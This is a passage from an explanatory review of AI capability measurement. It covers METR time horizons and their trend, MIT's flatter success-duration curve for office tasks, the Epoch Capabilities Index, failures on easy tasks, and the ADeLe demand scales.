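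Human success rates fell more slowly with task length than Ord's constant failure rate predicts. METR's human testers succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and still more than 20% of the time on twelve-hour tasks, where a constant failure rate predicts 0.4%. Ord gives 6.25% because he halves the success rate each time the task length doubles, but under his model it should be squared. He suggested that people may be better at repairing earlier errors, or that the human results combine people of different ability.

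By February 2026 Ord had changed his mind about the agents too. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he concluded that an agent's failure rate probably falls as it gets further into a task. He drew on Fergus Hamilton's fit of a curve with an extra parameter, which equals 1 if the failure rate is constant and is less than 1 if the rate falls. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, reports that Hamilton's values were 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people.

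Zhao's own argument is that a success-duration curve can't show this. Suppose half the tasks of every length have a half-life of 30 minutes and the other half 8 hours. Each task then has a constant failure rate. Average success is 58% on one-hour tasks and 36% on four-hour tasks, whereas a single constant rate that gave 58% at one hour would give only 12% at four. The failure rate seems to fall because nearly all the successes on four-hour tasks come from the easier half.

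Repeated attempts help to separate the explanations. If the failure rate is constant, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour task of the same kind. The curve for two successes should then be the ordinary curve shifted by one doubling of task length. A falling failure rate would shift it further. Zhao found no model whose curve had clearly shifted further, and for the five strongest models in METR's older data it had shifted less. That suggests that the risk of failure grows faster than task length. In the newer data, this result was no longer statistically clear when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times. A faster-growing risk could mean that errors compound as a task goes on or that longer tasks contain harder problems. Telling these apart would require testing the same task at several lengths.

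A model's repeated attempts at a task also agree more often than they would if its failures were random slips. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, whose horizon was then about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours and always failed on another third. If each attempt had been a coin toss, all six attempts would have agreed on only 3% of those tasks. Across all models and tasks, Nguyen and Fithian found unanimous results 83% of the time, against about 60% predicted from length alone. Tasks of equal length therefore differ a great deal in how hard they are for a model. A later section covers attempts to explain which tasks models do better on than length predicts.

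Recovery from mistakes also seems to matter. Kwa and colleagues read samples of failed attempts and found that in 12 of GPT-4's 31 sampled failures, the model had kept repeating an action that didn't work. The later model o1 did this in only 2 of 32, though half of its failures came from giving up too early.

### The trend since 2019

If AI masters short tasks first, time horizons should lengthen as models improve. On METR's tasks, they have grown by a factor of about 20,000.

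| Model | Released | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 hours 59 minutes |

The GPT-2 figure comes from Kwa and colleagues. The next five come from Time Horizon 1.1, an enlarged set of 228 tasks that METR released in January 2026. The last comes from METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), published in March after METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. The correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%, so the figures for late 2025 are probably a little high.

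Kwa and colleagues put the doubling time at 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240. In the January release, it was 196 days for the whole period since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Growth has evidently sped up, but some of the measured speedup comes from the choice of tasks. On the old set, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. The new tasks lowered the estimates for the GPT-4 models and raised those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which steepened the trend line.

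The newest values are also the least certain, because METR has few tasks long enough to challenge the best models. *How to game the METR plot*, a December 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that only 14 tasks were between one and four hours long, the range where that year's leading models stood. The enlarged set has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only 5 of them. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from under 3 hours to over 12.

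METR's March analysis shows how sensitive the estimates have become. When METR changed every Claude Opus 4.6 failure on a task under 15 minutes into a success, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. This happened because a few surprising failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, and a flatter curve stays above 50% for longer. Leaving out the tasks that METR had made public also cut the horizon, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Errors in the human times matter too, since only four in five of the researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. METR's rough correction for such errors lowers the Opus 4.6 figure by 25% to 40%.

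METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the enlarged task set as nearly saturated. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. That was still the last model on the chart when Nguyen and Fithian wrote about it in October. The horizons of later models are therefore unknown, and the end of the chart doesn't mean that horizons stopped growing.

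Researchers also dispute whether the growth is exponential. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) tried three shapes of growth within their own model. An S-shaped curve, which rises quickly and then levels off, fitted the data by far the best. It also fitted better than METR's exponential, though they concede that this comparison isn't rigorous because their model has more parameters. They reject METR's claim that the data show no sign of slowing.

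METR replies to such proposals that the early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so tiny differences in the data produce very different estimates of the ceiling. The jump from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 in three months is also evidence against a slowdown by early 2026, despite the wide error bars, but it doesn't rule out a later one. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argues that the data are too thin to choose between the growth curves.

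Whether progress runs from short tasks to long ones depends more on the direction of the curve than on its shape. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each model's overall ability without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with length, and after rescaling, their results almost matched METR's horizons. On all of these accounts, models have become better at long software tasks. The accounts differ on when models will manage tasks that take weeks or months.

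### The same measure in other domains

In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* estimated time horizons for nine existing benchmarks, using published scores instead of new tests. When a benchmark reported only an overall percentage, METR assumed the slope of 0.6 from its software tasks and found the horizon that would produce that score. It also estimated many of the human times, so each figure is rough.

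| Kind of task | 50% horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, contest mathematics, science questions | about 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer through its screen or web pages | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar |
| Driving (Tesla's driver-assistance system) | measured by distance between interventions | about 20 months |
| Questions about videos | no meaningful horizon | none |

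Growth looked exponential or faster in every domain where METR could measure a horizon, though driving improved much more slowly than the rest. The domains differed more in the length of their horizons than in their growth rates. Horizons for computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, a gap of about five to six and a half doublings. At four months per doubling, computer use is roughly two years behind software.

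The short horizons for computer use fit the raw scores. Ho (2025) reported in *Where's my ten minute AGI?* that the best system at the time scored 42.5% on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday desktop tasks that take people a median of 112 seconds, while people scored about 73%. The agents' plans were often sound, but more than three quarters of a sample of failures involved clicking in the wrong place. Misplaced clicks can't be the whole explanation, because agents also did badly on WebArena, where they could read the page as text.

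Results on the longer desktop jobs of OSWorld 2.0, from the previous section, suggest that agents have improved since. An agent with a two-minute horizon and a slope of 0.6 would complete about 3% of two-hour jobs. But the models tested averaged at least 0.3 out of 1 on nearly a quarter of the jobs longer than two hours. We can't calculate how much of the gap with software has closed, because the jobs are different and a score of 0.3 isn't a 30% chance of finishing.

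On OSWorld 2.0, the odds that a job was hard for the agents were four times as high for jobs over two hours as for jobs under half an hour. On METR's software tasks, a fourfold difference in length multiplies the odds of failure by 3.3. Most pairs made up of one job from each OSWorld 2.0 group differ in length by more than fourfold, so length probably predicts difficulty somewhat less well for desktop jobs than for software tasks. This is a loose estimate because the sample has so few short jobs.

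### Where length stops being a guide

Even within a domain, the length of a task doesn't always predict its difficulty well. In tests on videos, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly when the video was under two minutes and 67.4% when it was 30 to 60 minutes. METR suspects that a question about a long video needs no more steps of reasoning than a question about a short one. It then ran GPT-4o-mini on a benchmark that marks which parts of each video matter, and found that the length of those parts had little or no effect. Video length is a poor measure of how long a person would need to answer, though, since they can skip through the video.

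Price also fails as a substitute for length. On SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs, a job's price did not predict whether the model o1 would complete it. According to the January METR note, the reason is still unknown. These jobs are similar to the tasks on which METR's own curve works well, so even on such tasks, a sign that a job is bigger may not predict whether a model will complete it. In office work, covered in the next section, success falls much more gradually with length than it does in software.

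Even working time depends on who does the work. Kwa and colleagues gave some of METR's own programming problems to outside contractors, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The agents' results were in line with the contractors' times. An eight-hour horizon therefore means eight hours of work for a capable newcomer, which may be an hour or less for someone who knows the project. The agents also did worse on "messier" tasks of the same length, such as ones without clear feedback, although they improved on these at a similar rate.

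When tasks come from different domains, the shorter one can be harder for a model. A model with a horizon of 100 minutes in software and 2 minutes on the desktop, roughly where models stood in 2025, has a 69% chance of completing a 40-minute software task but only a 12% chance of completing a 20-minute desktop task. Comparisons across a wider range of domains give even stranger results. The January METR note puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. Ho cites a calculation by Tamay Besiroglu that chess programs already had horizons of hours or days in the early 1990s, though it relies on a speculative conversion from chess ratings to working time.

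One could correct for this by giving each domain its own horizon and letting all of them grow, which is a reasonable way to forecast when longer tasks in a measured domain will become feasible. But a domain's horizon comes from how well AI already does there, so it can't explain why software came before desktop work. It also doesn't help with work that nobody has measured. METR notes that its benchmarks leave out most of the key skills of management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

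## Short and long tasks in office work

METR's curves come mostly from software tasks that a program can mark. Researchers at MIT FutureTech have since drawn the same kind of curve for office work in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026). Their curve is much flatter, because AI models did only slightly worse on long tasks than on short ones. The researchers released a first version of the paper in spring 2026 and one with more than three times as many ratings on 21 July.

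### Waves and tides

The paper's title refers to two ways AI could improve, which differ in the slope of the success-duration curve. If the curve is steep, a model nearly always succeeds at tasks well below its time horizon and nearly always fails at tasks well above it, so an improvement mainly raises success on tasks near the horizon. People who do those tasks see AI quickly go from usually failing to usually succeeding, which Mertens and colleagues call a crashing wave. If the curve is flat, the same improvement raises success by a similar amount on tasks of every length, which they call a rising tide.

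METR's average slope is 0.6 log-odds per doubling of task length, or about 2.0 per tenfold increase (3.3 doublings). The MIT slope is 0.27 per tenfold increase. The table shows the effect of a 1 log-odds improvement on a model that succeeds at half of all two-hour tasks.

| Time the task takes a person | Steep curve (2.0 per tenfold) | Flat curve (0.27 per tenfold) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 minutes | 98% to 99% | 63% to 82% |
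| 2 hours | 50% to 73% | 50% to 73% |
| 200 hours | 2% to 5% | 37% to 61% |

Axios' *MIT study challenges AI job apocalypse narrative* (2026) took the spring results to mean that work would change broadly and gradually. A flat curve supports only the claim that the change would be broad. Mertens and colleagues point out that a tide can also rise quickly, so the pace of change has to be measured separately.

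### From job descriptions to ratings

The study started from the 18,786 tasks in O*NET. GPT-4 picked out the roughly 63% on which a language model could cut a worker's time by at least 10%. GPT-5 then wrote several concrete versions, or instances, of each task. It checked that each instance covered a meaningful part of the original task, required only text, and contained all the information needed, and it rewrote those that failed.

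One task, rated at five minutes, is to prepare three restaurant bills for one table, with a happy-hour discount, two tax rates and a shared plate of calamari. Another, rated at four hours, is to prepare a status presentation on a delayed software project. A third, rated at a week, is to design a nine-month programme to train future managers at a manufacturing firm.

The researchers gave the instances to 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025 and limited answers to 700 words. They recruited raters in the United States through the online platform Prolific, and each rater needed at least six months' experience in the occupation. A rater first confirmed that an instance was realistic and representative, then scored five models' answers on a scale of 1 to 9. The researchers did not tell raters that AI had written the answers. Nearly all the raters read the answers before estimating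 how long the task would take a person.

The July version contains 60,845 ratings of answers to 12,078 instances, drawn from 6,648 O*NET tasks. The researchers discarded and replaced about 43% of the data they first collected, mostly because responses were careless or implausible. The median instance would take a person 2 hours 45 minutes, but one in ten would take half an hour or less and another one in ten 25 hours or more. An answer counted as a success if it scored 7 or more, meaning a manager would find it at least minimally sufficient without edits. One model failed the restaurant task because it charged each party $6 for half the calamari, when the discounted share was $3.

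### A curve that barely falls

Across all models and tasks, 60% of answers were usable without edits. The log-odds of success fell by 0.27 with each tenfold increase in task length. The fitted curve gives a success rate of about 70% for a five-minute task, 59% for a four-hour task and 53% for a 40-hour task.

Raising the standard for answers lowers the success rate, but the curve of success against task length stays as flat or becomes flatter. On a task of median length, the fitted curves for models released in 2025 give success rates of 64% for minimally sufficient answers, 53% for answers of at least average quality and 30% for superior ones.

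Newer models improved on older ones in a different way than larger models improved on smaller ones. The success rates below come from the paper's fitted curves, where large models are those with more than 100 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

| Models compared | Five-minute task | 40-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| Released before 2025, then in 2025 | 65%, then 72% | 47%, then 56% |
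| Small, then large | 65%, then 75% | 50%, then 55% |

Newer models outperformed older ones by a similar amount at every task length, but larger models outperformed smaller ones most on short tasks. Mertens and colleagues suggest that long tasks may require extra training in how to combine steps, which size alone doesn't provide. Large and small models may also differ in other ways, such as training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

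The slope varies between groups of occupations, and in about half of them it is statistically indistinguishable from zero. That isn't evidence that length makes no difference in those groups. In the smaller spring version, about three quarters of the groups had slopes indistinguishable from zero, and some had very little data (farming, fishing and forestry had only 40 ratings). With more data, a slope became detectable in more groups.

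### Small gains and a fast doubling time

Among the leading models of each quarter, the log-odds of success rose by 0.411 a year. At that pace, a success rate rises in a year from 50% to 60%, or from 70% to 78%. Murray writes in *How will AI automation hit*, an article from MIT's business school, that the failure rate halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years.

The same data imply that the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months, which sounds much faster. For the leading models, a tenfold increase in length lowers the log-odds of success by 0.308, so one doubling lowers them by only 0.093. A year's progress raises the log-odds by 0.411, which offsets 4.4 doublings, or one every 2.7 months. If a tenfold increase in length lowered the log-odds by 1.08 instead, the same yearly progress would offset only 1.3 doublings, and the doubling time would be 9.5 months.

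A nearly flat curve also produces implausibly long time horizons. By the paper's formula, the 50% horizon of the leading models rose from roughly 30 hours in the second quarter of 2024 to more than 1,000 hours in the third quarter of 2025. That is about half a year of full-time work, far longer than almost any task in the survey. Over the same period, success on 90-minute tasks rose only from about 60% to just over 70%. For this reason, Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates.

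Measured that way, models have improved much faster at software tasks than at office work. METR's doubling time of 131 days since 2023 and its slope of 0.6 per doubling imply a gain of about 1.7 log-odds a year. A software task that models complete half the time would reach a success rate of 84% a year later, compared with 60% for an office task. Doubling times alone would suggest the opposite, since office work's is shorter, at 2.7 months.

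### Why the curve is flatter than METR's

At the MIT slope, a success rate of 60% falls to 53% when tasks are ten times as long. Mertens and colleagues also re-estimated the slope in METR's data and got −1.08, which would reduce success to 34%, but they didn't publish the analysis. The context implies that this slope is also per tenfold increase in task length, but they don't say whether they fitted one curve to all the models or a separate curve to each. METR fits a separate curve to each, and at its average slope of about −2.0, success would fall to 17%.

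Pooling the models could explain the difference between −1.08 and −2.0. Suppose two models have horizons of 6 minutes and 10 hours, and each has a slope of −2.0. They succeed on 12% and 88% of one-hour tasks, an average of 50%, and on 2% and 50% of ten-hour tasks, an average of 26%. The average falls by only about 1.05 log-odds, though each model's curve falls by 2.0.

Pooling models has little effect on the MIT result. The slope was −0.24 with raters' characteristics held constant, and −0.25 after also allowing for differences between models. A model-by-model comparison would therefore probably show a larger disagreement with METR, closer to sevenfold than fourfold.

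Mertens and colleagues considered whether METR's very short tasks, some lasting only seconds, were responsible. Leaving out the shortest changed their estimate for METR's data only from −1.08 to −0.99. They also tested whether errors in the raters' time estimates could have flattened a steep curve. For random errors to do this, the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5. That seems too large to be the whole explanation, but the test assumes that the errors are unrelated to how raters judged the answers.

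Careless rating is another possibility, because random scores would hide the effects of both length and progress. Raters who passed every attention check recorded progress of 0.41 log-odds a year, compared with 0.34 among those who failed one. Carelessness may therefore have hidden some of the progress, but the slope with length was the same in both groups. This doesn't rule out mistakes that attentive raters also make, such as missing an error in a long, plausible plan.

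Mertens and colleagues think the kind of task may be a more important explanation. METR's tasks have definite right answers, whereas many office tasks can be done acceptably in several ways. Like Ord, Mertens and colleagues assume in their mathematical account of the slope that one fatal mistake ruins a chain of steps, so the curve is steep if longer tasks contain many more critical steps. An early bug can break all the code built on it, but a training programme with a weak budget section may still have usable selection criteria. METR also describes its horizon as an amount of serial human labour, but a week of office work may consist largely of parts that don't depend on one another.

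Subject matter alone can't explain the difference. In the spring version, tasks from computer and mathematical occupations had a slope of −0.25, close to the average for all work. If METR's curve were steep because its tasks involved software, the curve for these tasks should have been steep too. This suggests that how the researchers posed and marked the tasks contributed to the difference.

### Short answers to long tasks

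Every answer had to fit within 700 words, including answers to tasks that would take a person a week. GPT-5 also had instructions to keep each scenario under 150 words and ensure that a good response would fit on three pages. The week-long management task ends with a request for a description of the programme and how to evaluate it. A person might spend the week interviewing supervisors, negotiating with the union and checking costs, but the model only has to write the plan. For such tasks, the study may compare the time needed to do the work with the quality of a short document about it.

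Providing all the information in advance probably flattens the curve further. Long jobs are often long because someone has to find information, wait for replies or discover that an earlier assumption was wrong. The screening removed instances that needed outside action or missing information, which are some of the main reasons long tasks might be harder for a model. The results are better evidence of how well models answer self-contained requests than of how well they carry out long projects.

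In April, MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) mentioned findings that AI was failing at more than 95% of remote freelance projects. That is very different from 60% success, but the freelance results cover whole projects judged by a different standard, so they don't show how much the screening matters.

The blog post *Rising Tides*, written by a layperson with help from chatbots, raises several objections to the spring version. One is that raters may have tired or marked long tasks more generously, which would flatten the curve. This is plausible, since checking a week-long plan properly takes far more effort than checking a restaurant bill. The flat slopes at higher standards are only weak evidence against this, because generous marking could raise scores at every standard.

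The post also gives a reason to doubt the time estimates. In one task, a tutor has to outline a 30-minute online session. The time estimate for the task is also 30 minutes, so the rater may have given the length of the session instead of the time needed to plan it. Another objection is that people on Prolific probably guessed they were marking AI's work. That could have made them harsher or kinder overall, but it would change the slope only if it affected long and short tasks differently.

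The post's objection to the standard of success matters more for the 60% figure than for the slope. A lawyer may still need to check a minimally sufficient legal document, and checking it could use up the time saved. Mertens and colleagues warn against reading success rates as the share of tasks that firms can or should automate.

Anthropic's January 2026 Economic Index, which examined actual use of Claude both in its chat application and through other companies' software, also found that Claude succeeds less often on tasks that would take a person longer. This supports the direction of the MIT result but is a poor check on how steeply success falls, because people choose which tasks to bring to Claude and may avoid the long ones they expect it to fail.

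### The projection to 2030

Mertens and colleagues project that leading models will complete most text-based tasks at a minimally sufficient standard 88% to 97% of the time by 2030. The projection adds 0.411 log-odds for each year of model releases and keeps the slope constant. By this formula, the success rate on a task of median length reaches about 93% at the start of 2030.

By the same formula, AI would not reach 99% success on that task until late 2034. At this pace, going from 50% to 99% takes about 11 years, compared with about 2.7 years for a software task that gains 1.7 log-odds a year. AI can therefore spend years usually doing an office task acceptably while someone still has to check for failures.

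The researchers describe their projection as an upper bound because the cost of computing power, slower improvement in algorithms or hardware limits could slow progress. A different curve shape gave similar results, so the projection depends less on the logistic formula, but this doesn't test whether the yearly gain will continue. Progress could also be faster than they assume. The newest models in the study date from August 2025, and METR's time horizons more than tripled between GPT-5 that month and Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Gains in software tasks may not carry over to office work, but they are a reason to doubt that 0.411 a year is the maximum.

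### How much order remains

The MIT results support only a weak form of the bottom-up claim. Short tasks have higher average success rates, and in the fitted trend they reach any given rate sooner, by about nine months for a tenfold difference in length. But success rates rise together at all lengths. When Mertens and colleagues let the slope between success and task length change over time, they found no statistically significant change.

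Length is a very weak predictor of which individual office tasks a model will complete. When one task is ten times as long as another and a model completes only one of them, the pooled curve implies that it completes the shorter one about 57% of the time. The figure is 88% for METR's software tasks, and it would be 50% if length made no difference. Within a single occupation the slope is even flatter, at −0.17, which lowers the figure to 54%.

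The kind of work matters more to AI's success rate than the length of the task. Murray reports success rates below 50% for legal tasks and above 70% for tasks in installation, maintenance and repair, a gap of more than 20 points. By comparison, if AI succeeds at a task 60% of the time, its success rate on a task a hundred times as long is 13 points lower. The study includes only the parts of repair work that can be done in writing, so the results don't mean that AI is better at repairing machines than at practising law.

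## Whether a model that solves hard tasks also solves easy ones

An average success rate doesn't show which tasks a model completes. A model that succeeds at 60% of a set of tasks might complete the easiest 60%, or a mix of easy and hard ones. If the nesting version of the bottom-up claim is right, it completes the easiest ones, and anyone who has seen it do a hard task can trust it with easier tasks.

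### An unbroken run or a curve

In the strict sense, nesting means that a model solves every task up to some level of difficulty and fails every task beyond it. Psychologists call this pattern a Guttman scale. Ten tasks allow 1,024 patterns of success and failure, and only 11 of them fit this definition, so the strict version is very easy to refute. A person or a model can break the pattern with one careless mistake on an easy task.

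A looser, statistical version requires only that the chance of success falls as tasks get harder, so a model can still fail some easy tasks. By METR's formula, with its average slope, a model with a 12-hour horizon still fails about 3% of 15-minute tasks. A model that fails easy tasks much more often than the formula predicts, or that fails the same easy task every time, would be evidence against this version.

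### One number for each model

The simplest statistical version gives each model a single ability number and each benchmark a single difficulty number. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried this on a large collection of published and in-house results. Their formula is:

score = σ(*α* × (*C* − *D*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope *α* determines how sharply scores rise with capability. When *C* equals *D*, the model scores 50%. This is the Rasch model from the first section with a slope added and whole benchmarks in place of single questions.

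Ho and colleagues estimate a capability of 1.60 for GPT-4 and 2.65 for GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting. Suppose both models take two invented benchmarks, each with a slope of 4. On the harder one, GPT-5's capability exceeds the difficulty by 0.25, so its predicted score is σ(4 × 0.25) = σ(1), or about 73%.

| Model | Easier benchmark (*D* = 1.2) | Harder benchmark (*D* = 2.4) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (*C* = 1.60) | 83% | 4% |
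| GPT-5 (*C* = 2.65) | 99.7% | 73% |

With equal slopes, the more capable model leads on both benchmarks, and both models do better on the easier one. If the slopes differ, a model can do worse on the easier benchmark and still fit the formula. For example, if the easier benchmark had a slope of only 0.5, GPT-5 would score 67% on it and 73% on the harder one. Slopes are low when a benchmark mixes questions of very different difficulty.

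Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairings of model and benchmark. A computer searched for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that brought the predicted scores closest to the real ones. To set the scale's zero and unit, they fixed the WinoGrande benchmark at a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. They used no data on release dates, computing use or human working times.

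The fitted formula accounted for 86% of the variation in scores, which is good, though having 253 adjustable numbers makes a good fit easier. Among benchmarks with more than 25 scores, it accounted for 71% of the variation on average. A straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fitted about as well as the S-shaped curve, so the result doesn't depend on the curve's exact shape. The capability numbers also accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons, so models that do well across this mixture of tests also tend to complete longer software tasks.

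Epoch AI, where Ho works, has turned the method into a regularly updated score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which now draws on 41 benchmarks. For convenience, the index rescales the method's scores so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5, at its medium setting, gets 150, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Because the index links easy benchmarks to hard ones through models tested on both, it can compare models released years apart, even when the older one would score zero on the newer one's tests.

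### What one number hides

A good fit is weaker evidence for nesting than it looks. The models in the data date from 2023 onwards, when models were improving at almost everything. Even if programming and understanding images were entirely separate abilities, a single number would fit both as long as both rose from year to year. Comparing models of similar overall capability is a fairer test.

Such comparisons show that models have different strengths. On SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than the formula predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that Anthropic optimises its models more for code and Google DeepMind more for images. They also cite an analysis by Greg Burnham in which two numbers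 per model explained most of the variation. The number that explained more was general capability, and Burnham named the other "Claudiness", a combination of strong programming with weak vision and mathematics. Epoch publishes separate versions of its index for software engineering and mathematics.

Ho and colleagues tested whether the general number mostly reflects how hard companies train for well-known tests. They fitted the model separately to benchmarks that AI companies had publicised and to ones they hadn't. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the publicised benchmarks, which is roughly a fifth of a year's progress at the current rate of 0.55 units a year. The difference was small enough to be due to chance.

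The more serious limitation for nesting is that the formula uses averages. A model that scores 73% could have missed the hardest 27% of the questions or a random 27%, and the benchmark's place on the scale would be the same. Only results on individual questions can show whether a model's failures lie at the hard end.

### Failures at the easy end

The best-known study of this kind, by Zhou and colleagues in 2024, examined whether several families of language models did better on tasks that people find easier, how often they avoided a question, and whether rewording it changed the result. As noted in the first section, even after scaling, there was no range of easy questions that the models reliably got right.

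This suggests that the curve levels off below 100% at the easy end. Even a small gap can matter. If a model fails 5% of easy tasks however capable it becomes, and the failures are independent, it will fail about 40% of jobs made up of ten such tasks. But some apparent failures may be due to the tests, since Ho and colleagues point out that errors in a benchmark can keep any model from reaching 100%.

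Newer models still fail some easy tasks, though stronger ones fail fewer. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) tested whether models could still follow an instruction after small changes to it. On one type of instruction, GPT-5 scored 96% on the ordinary measure and 88% on the stricter one, while the smaller model Qwen3-32B scored 83% and 40%.

Irrelevant information can have a larger effect. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), language models took a graduate economics exam in which some versions of the problems contained a red herring. The red herring lowered accuracy by about 13 percentage points overall, and by 21 points on problems that a model otherwise solved at least half the time. Accuracy fell most on the problems that the models had rated as easy. Part of this pattern is inevitable, because accuracy can't fall on a problem that a model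 never solves. The models could also pick out the very hardest problems, but otherwise their difficulty ratings barely matched their own success rates.

Claude Opus 4.6's surprising failures on METR's short tasks, described earlier, are another example. These studies differ too much in design from the 2024 study to show how fast such failures are disappearing.

### Adding numbers and counting zeros

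Experimental economists often need a task that takes people some effort, such as adding numbers or counting the zeros in a table. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) gave eight of these tasks to 23 models that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released between February 2025 and March 2026. Each model received a screenshot of the task and made 20 attempts, and only an exactly correct answer counted.

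| Task | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Add three numbers of up to three digits | 100% |
| Find the two numbers in a grid of 16 that add up to 10 | 97.6% |
| Decode seven digits into letters using a key | 94.1% |
| Continue a number sequence | 90.0% |
| Copy 12 distorted letters and digits | 77.4% |
| Copy nine symbols, such as slashes, brackets and spaces | 37.0% |
| Count the zeros in a table of 150 digits | 27.2% |
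| Complete a 6 × 6 Sudoku | 25.0% |

The Sudoku result doesn't contradict the bottom-up claim, since people find Sudoku hard too. Copying nine symbols is a better counterexample, because people can do it with almost no thought, yet the models did it far less reliably than they continued number sequences. Belotti and colleagues also describe counting zeros as less demanding for people than addition. But they didn't measure how often people get these tasks right, and anyone counting 150 digits can lose their place.

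The test conditions made the hard tasks harder. Each answer, including any reasoning before it, had to fit within 2,048 tokens, the small units in which models read and write. A model failed the attempt if it reached that limit or took longer than two minutes. Solving a Sudoku step by step or going through a table digit by digit can easily use that many tokens, so the low scores may partly reflect the token limit.

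The averages also include small, cheap models. Gemini 3.1 Pro counted the zeros correctly 85% of the time and copied the symbols correctly 75% of the time, and GPT-5.2 solved 85% of the Sudokus. These were the best results among 23 models with only 20 attempts each, so luck probably raised them somewhat. A score of 85%, or 17 out of 20, is compatible with a true success rate from about 62% to 97%. Even so, the averages clearly understate what the best models could do.

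No single model was best at every task, so one ability number doesn't fully describe these models. Choosing the best model for each task would have given 93.1% accuracy on average, compared with 82.5% for the best single model, though chance also explains some of this difference. The gaps are also shrinking. Average accuracy rose by 22 points from Gemini 2.5 Pro to 3.1 Pro and by 21 points from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, though Claude Sonnet 4.6 did slightly worse than 4.5.

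### Eighteen scales instead of one

Lexin Zhou, who led the 2024 study, later worked on a way to predict such failures. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature* in 2026) introduced a framework called ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels". ADeLe rates each question from 0 to 5 or more on 18 scales. Eleven cover mental abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding other people's minds, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two are how unusual the question is and its volume, which rises with the logarithm of the time a competent person would need. Task length, the only measure of difficulty in METR's curve, corresponds to only one of the 18 scales, volume.

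A puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away might rate 4 for understanding minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. The separate volume scale covers tasks that are hard only because they are long. An exercise with ten simple additions offers more chances for error than an exercise with one, but it requires no better grasp of arithmetic.

The researchers had GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. On a sample, its ratings correlated at 0.86 on average with the ratings that five people had agreed on. The researchers also ran 15 models on the questions and estimated each model's ability on every scale. An ability of 4.3 in natural science, for example, means that the model correctly answers half the questions at level 4.3 if no other demand is higher.

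A simplified example with four scales shows what a single number leaves out. Model A's abilities and the question's demands come from the paper, and model B is added for comparison.

| | Scale 1 | Scale 2 | Scale 3 | Scale 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability of model A | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2.25 |
| Ability of model B | 1 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Demands of the question | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1.25 |

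Model A will probably fail the question because it requires level 4 on the second scale, where model A has only reached level 2. Model B will probably succeed, even though it is weaker overall. Judging by the averages alone, we would expect both models to succeed and model A to be more likely to.

To test the ratings, Zhou and colleagues trained a program to predict from them which questions a model would get right. Their measure of accuracy, which works like concordance, is the chance that the program gave a higher probability of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5.

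| Basis for the prediction | Tasks like those in training | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADeLe's ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| A language model trained on the questions' text | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| The model's average score | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

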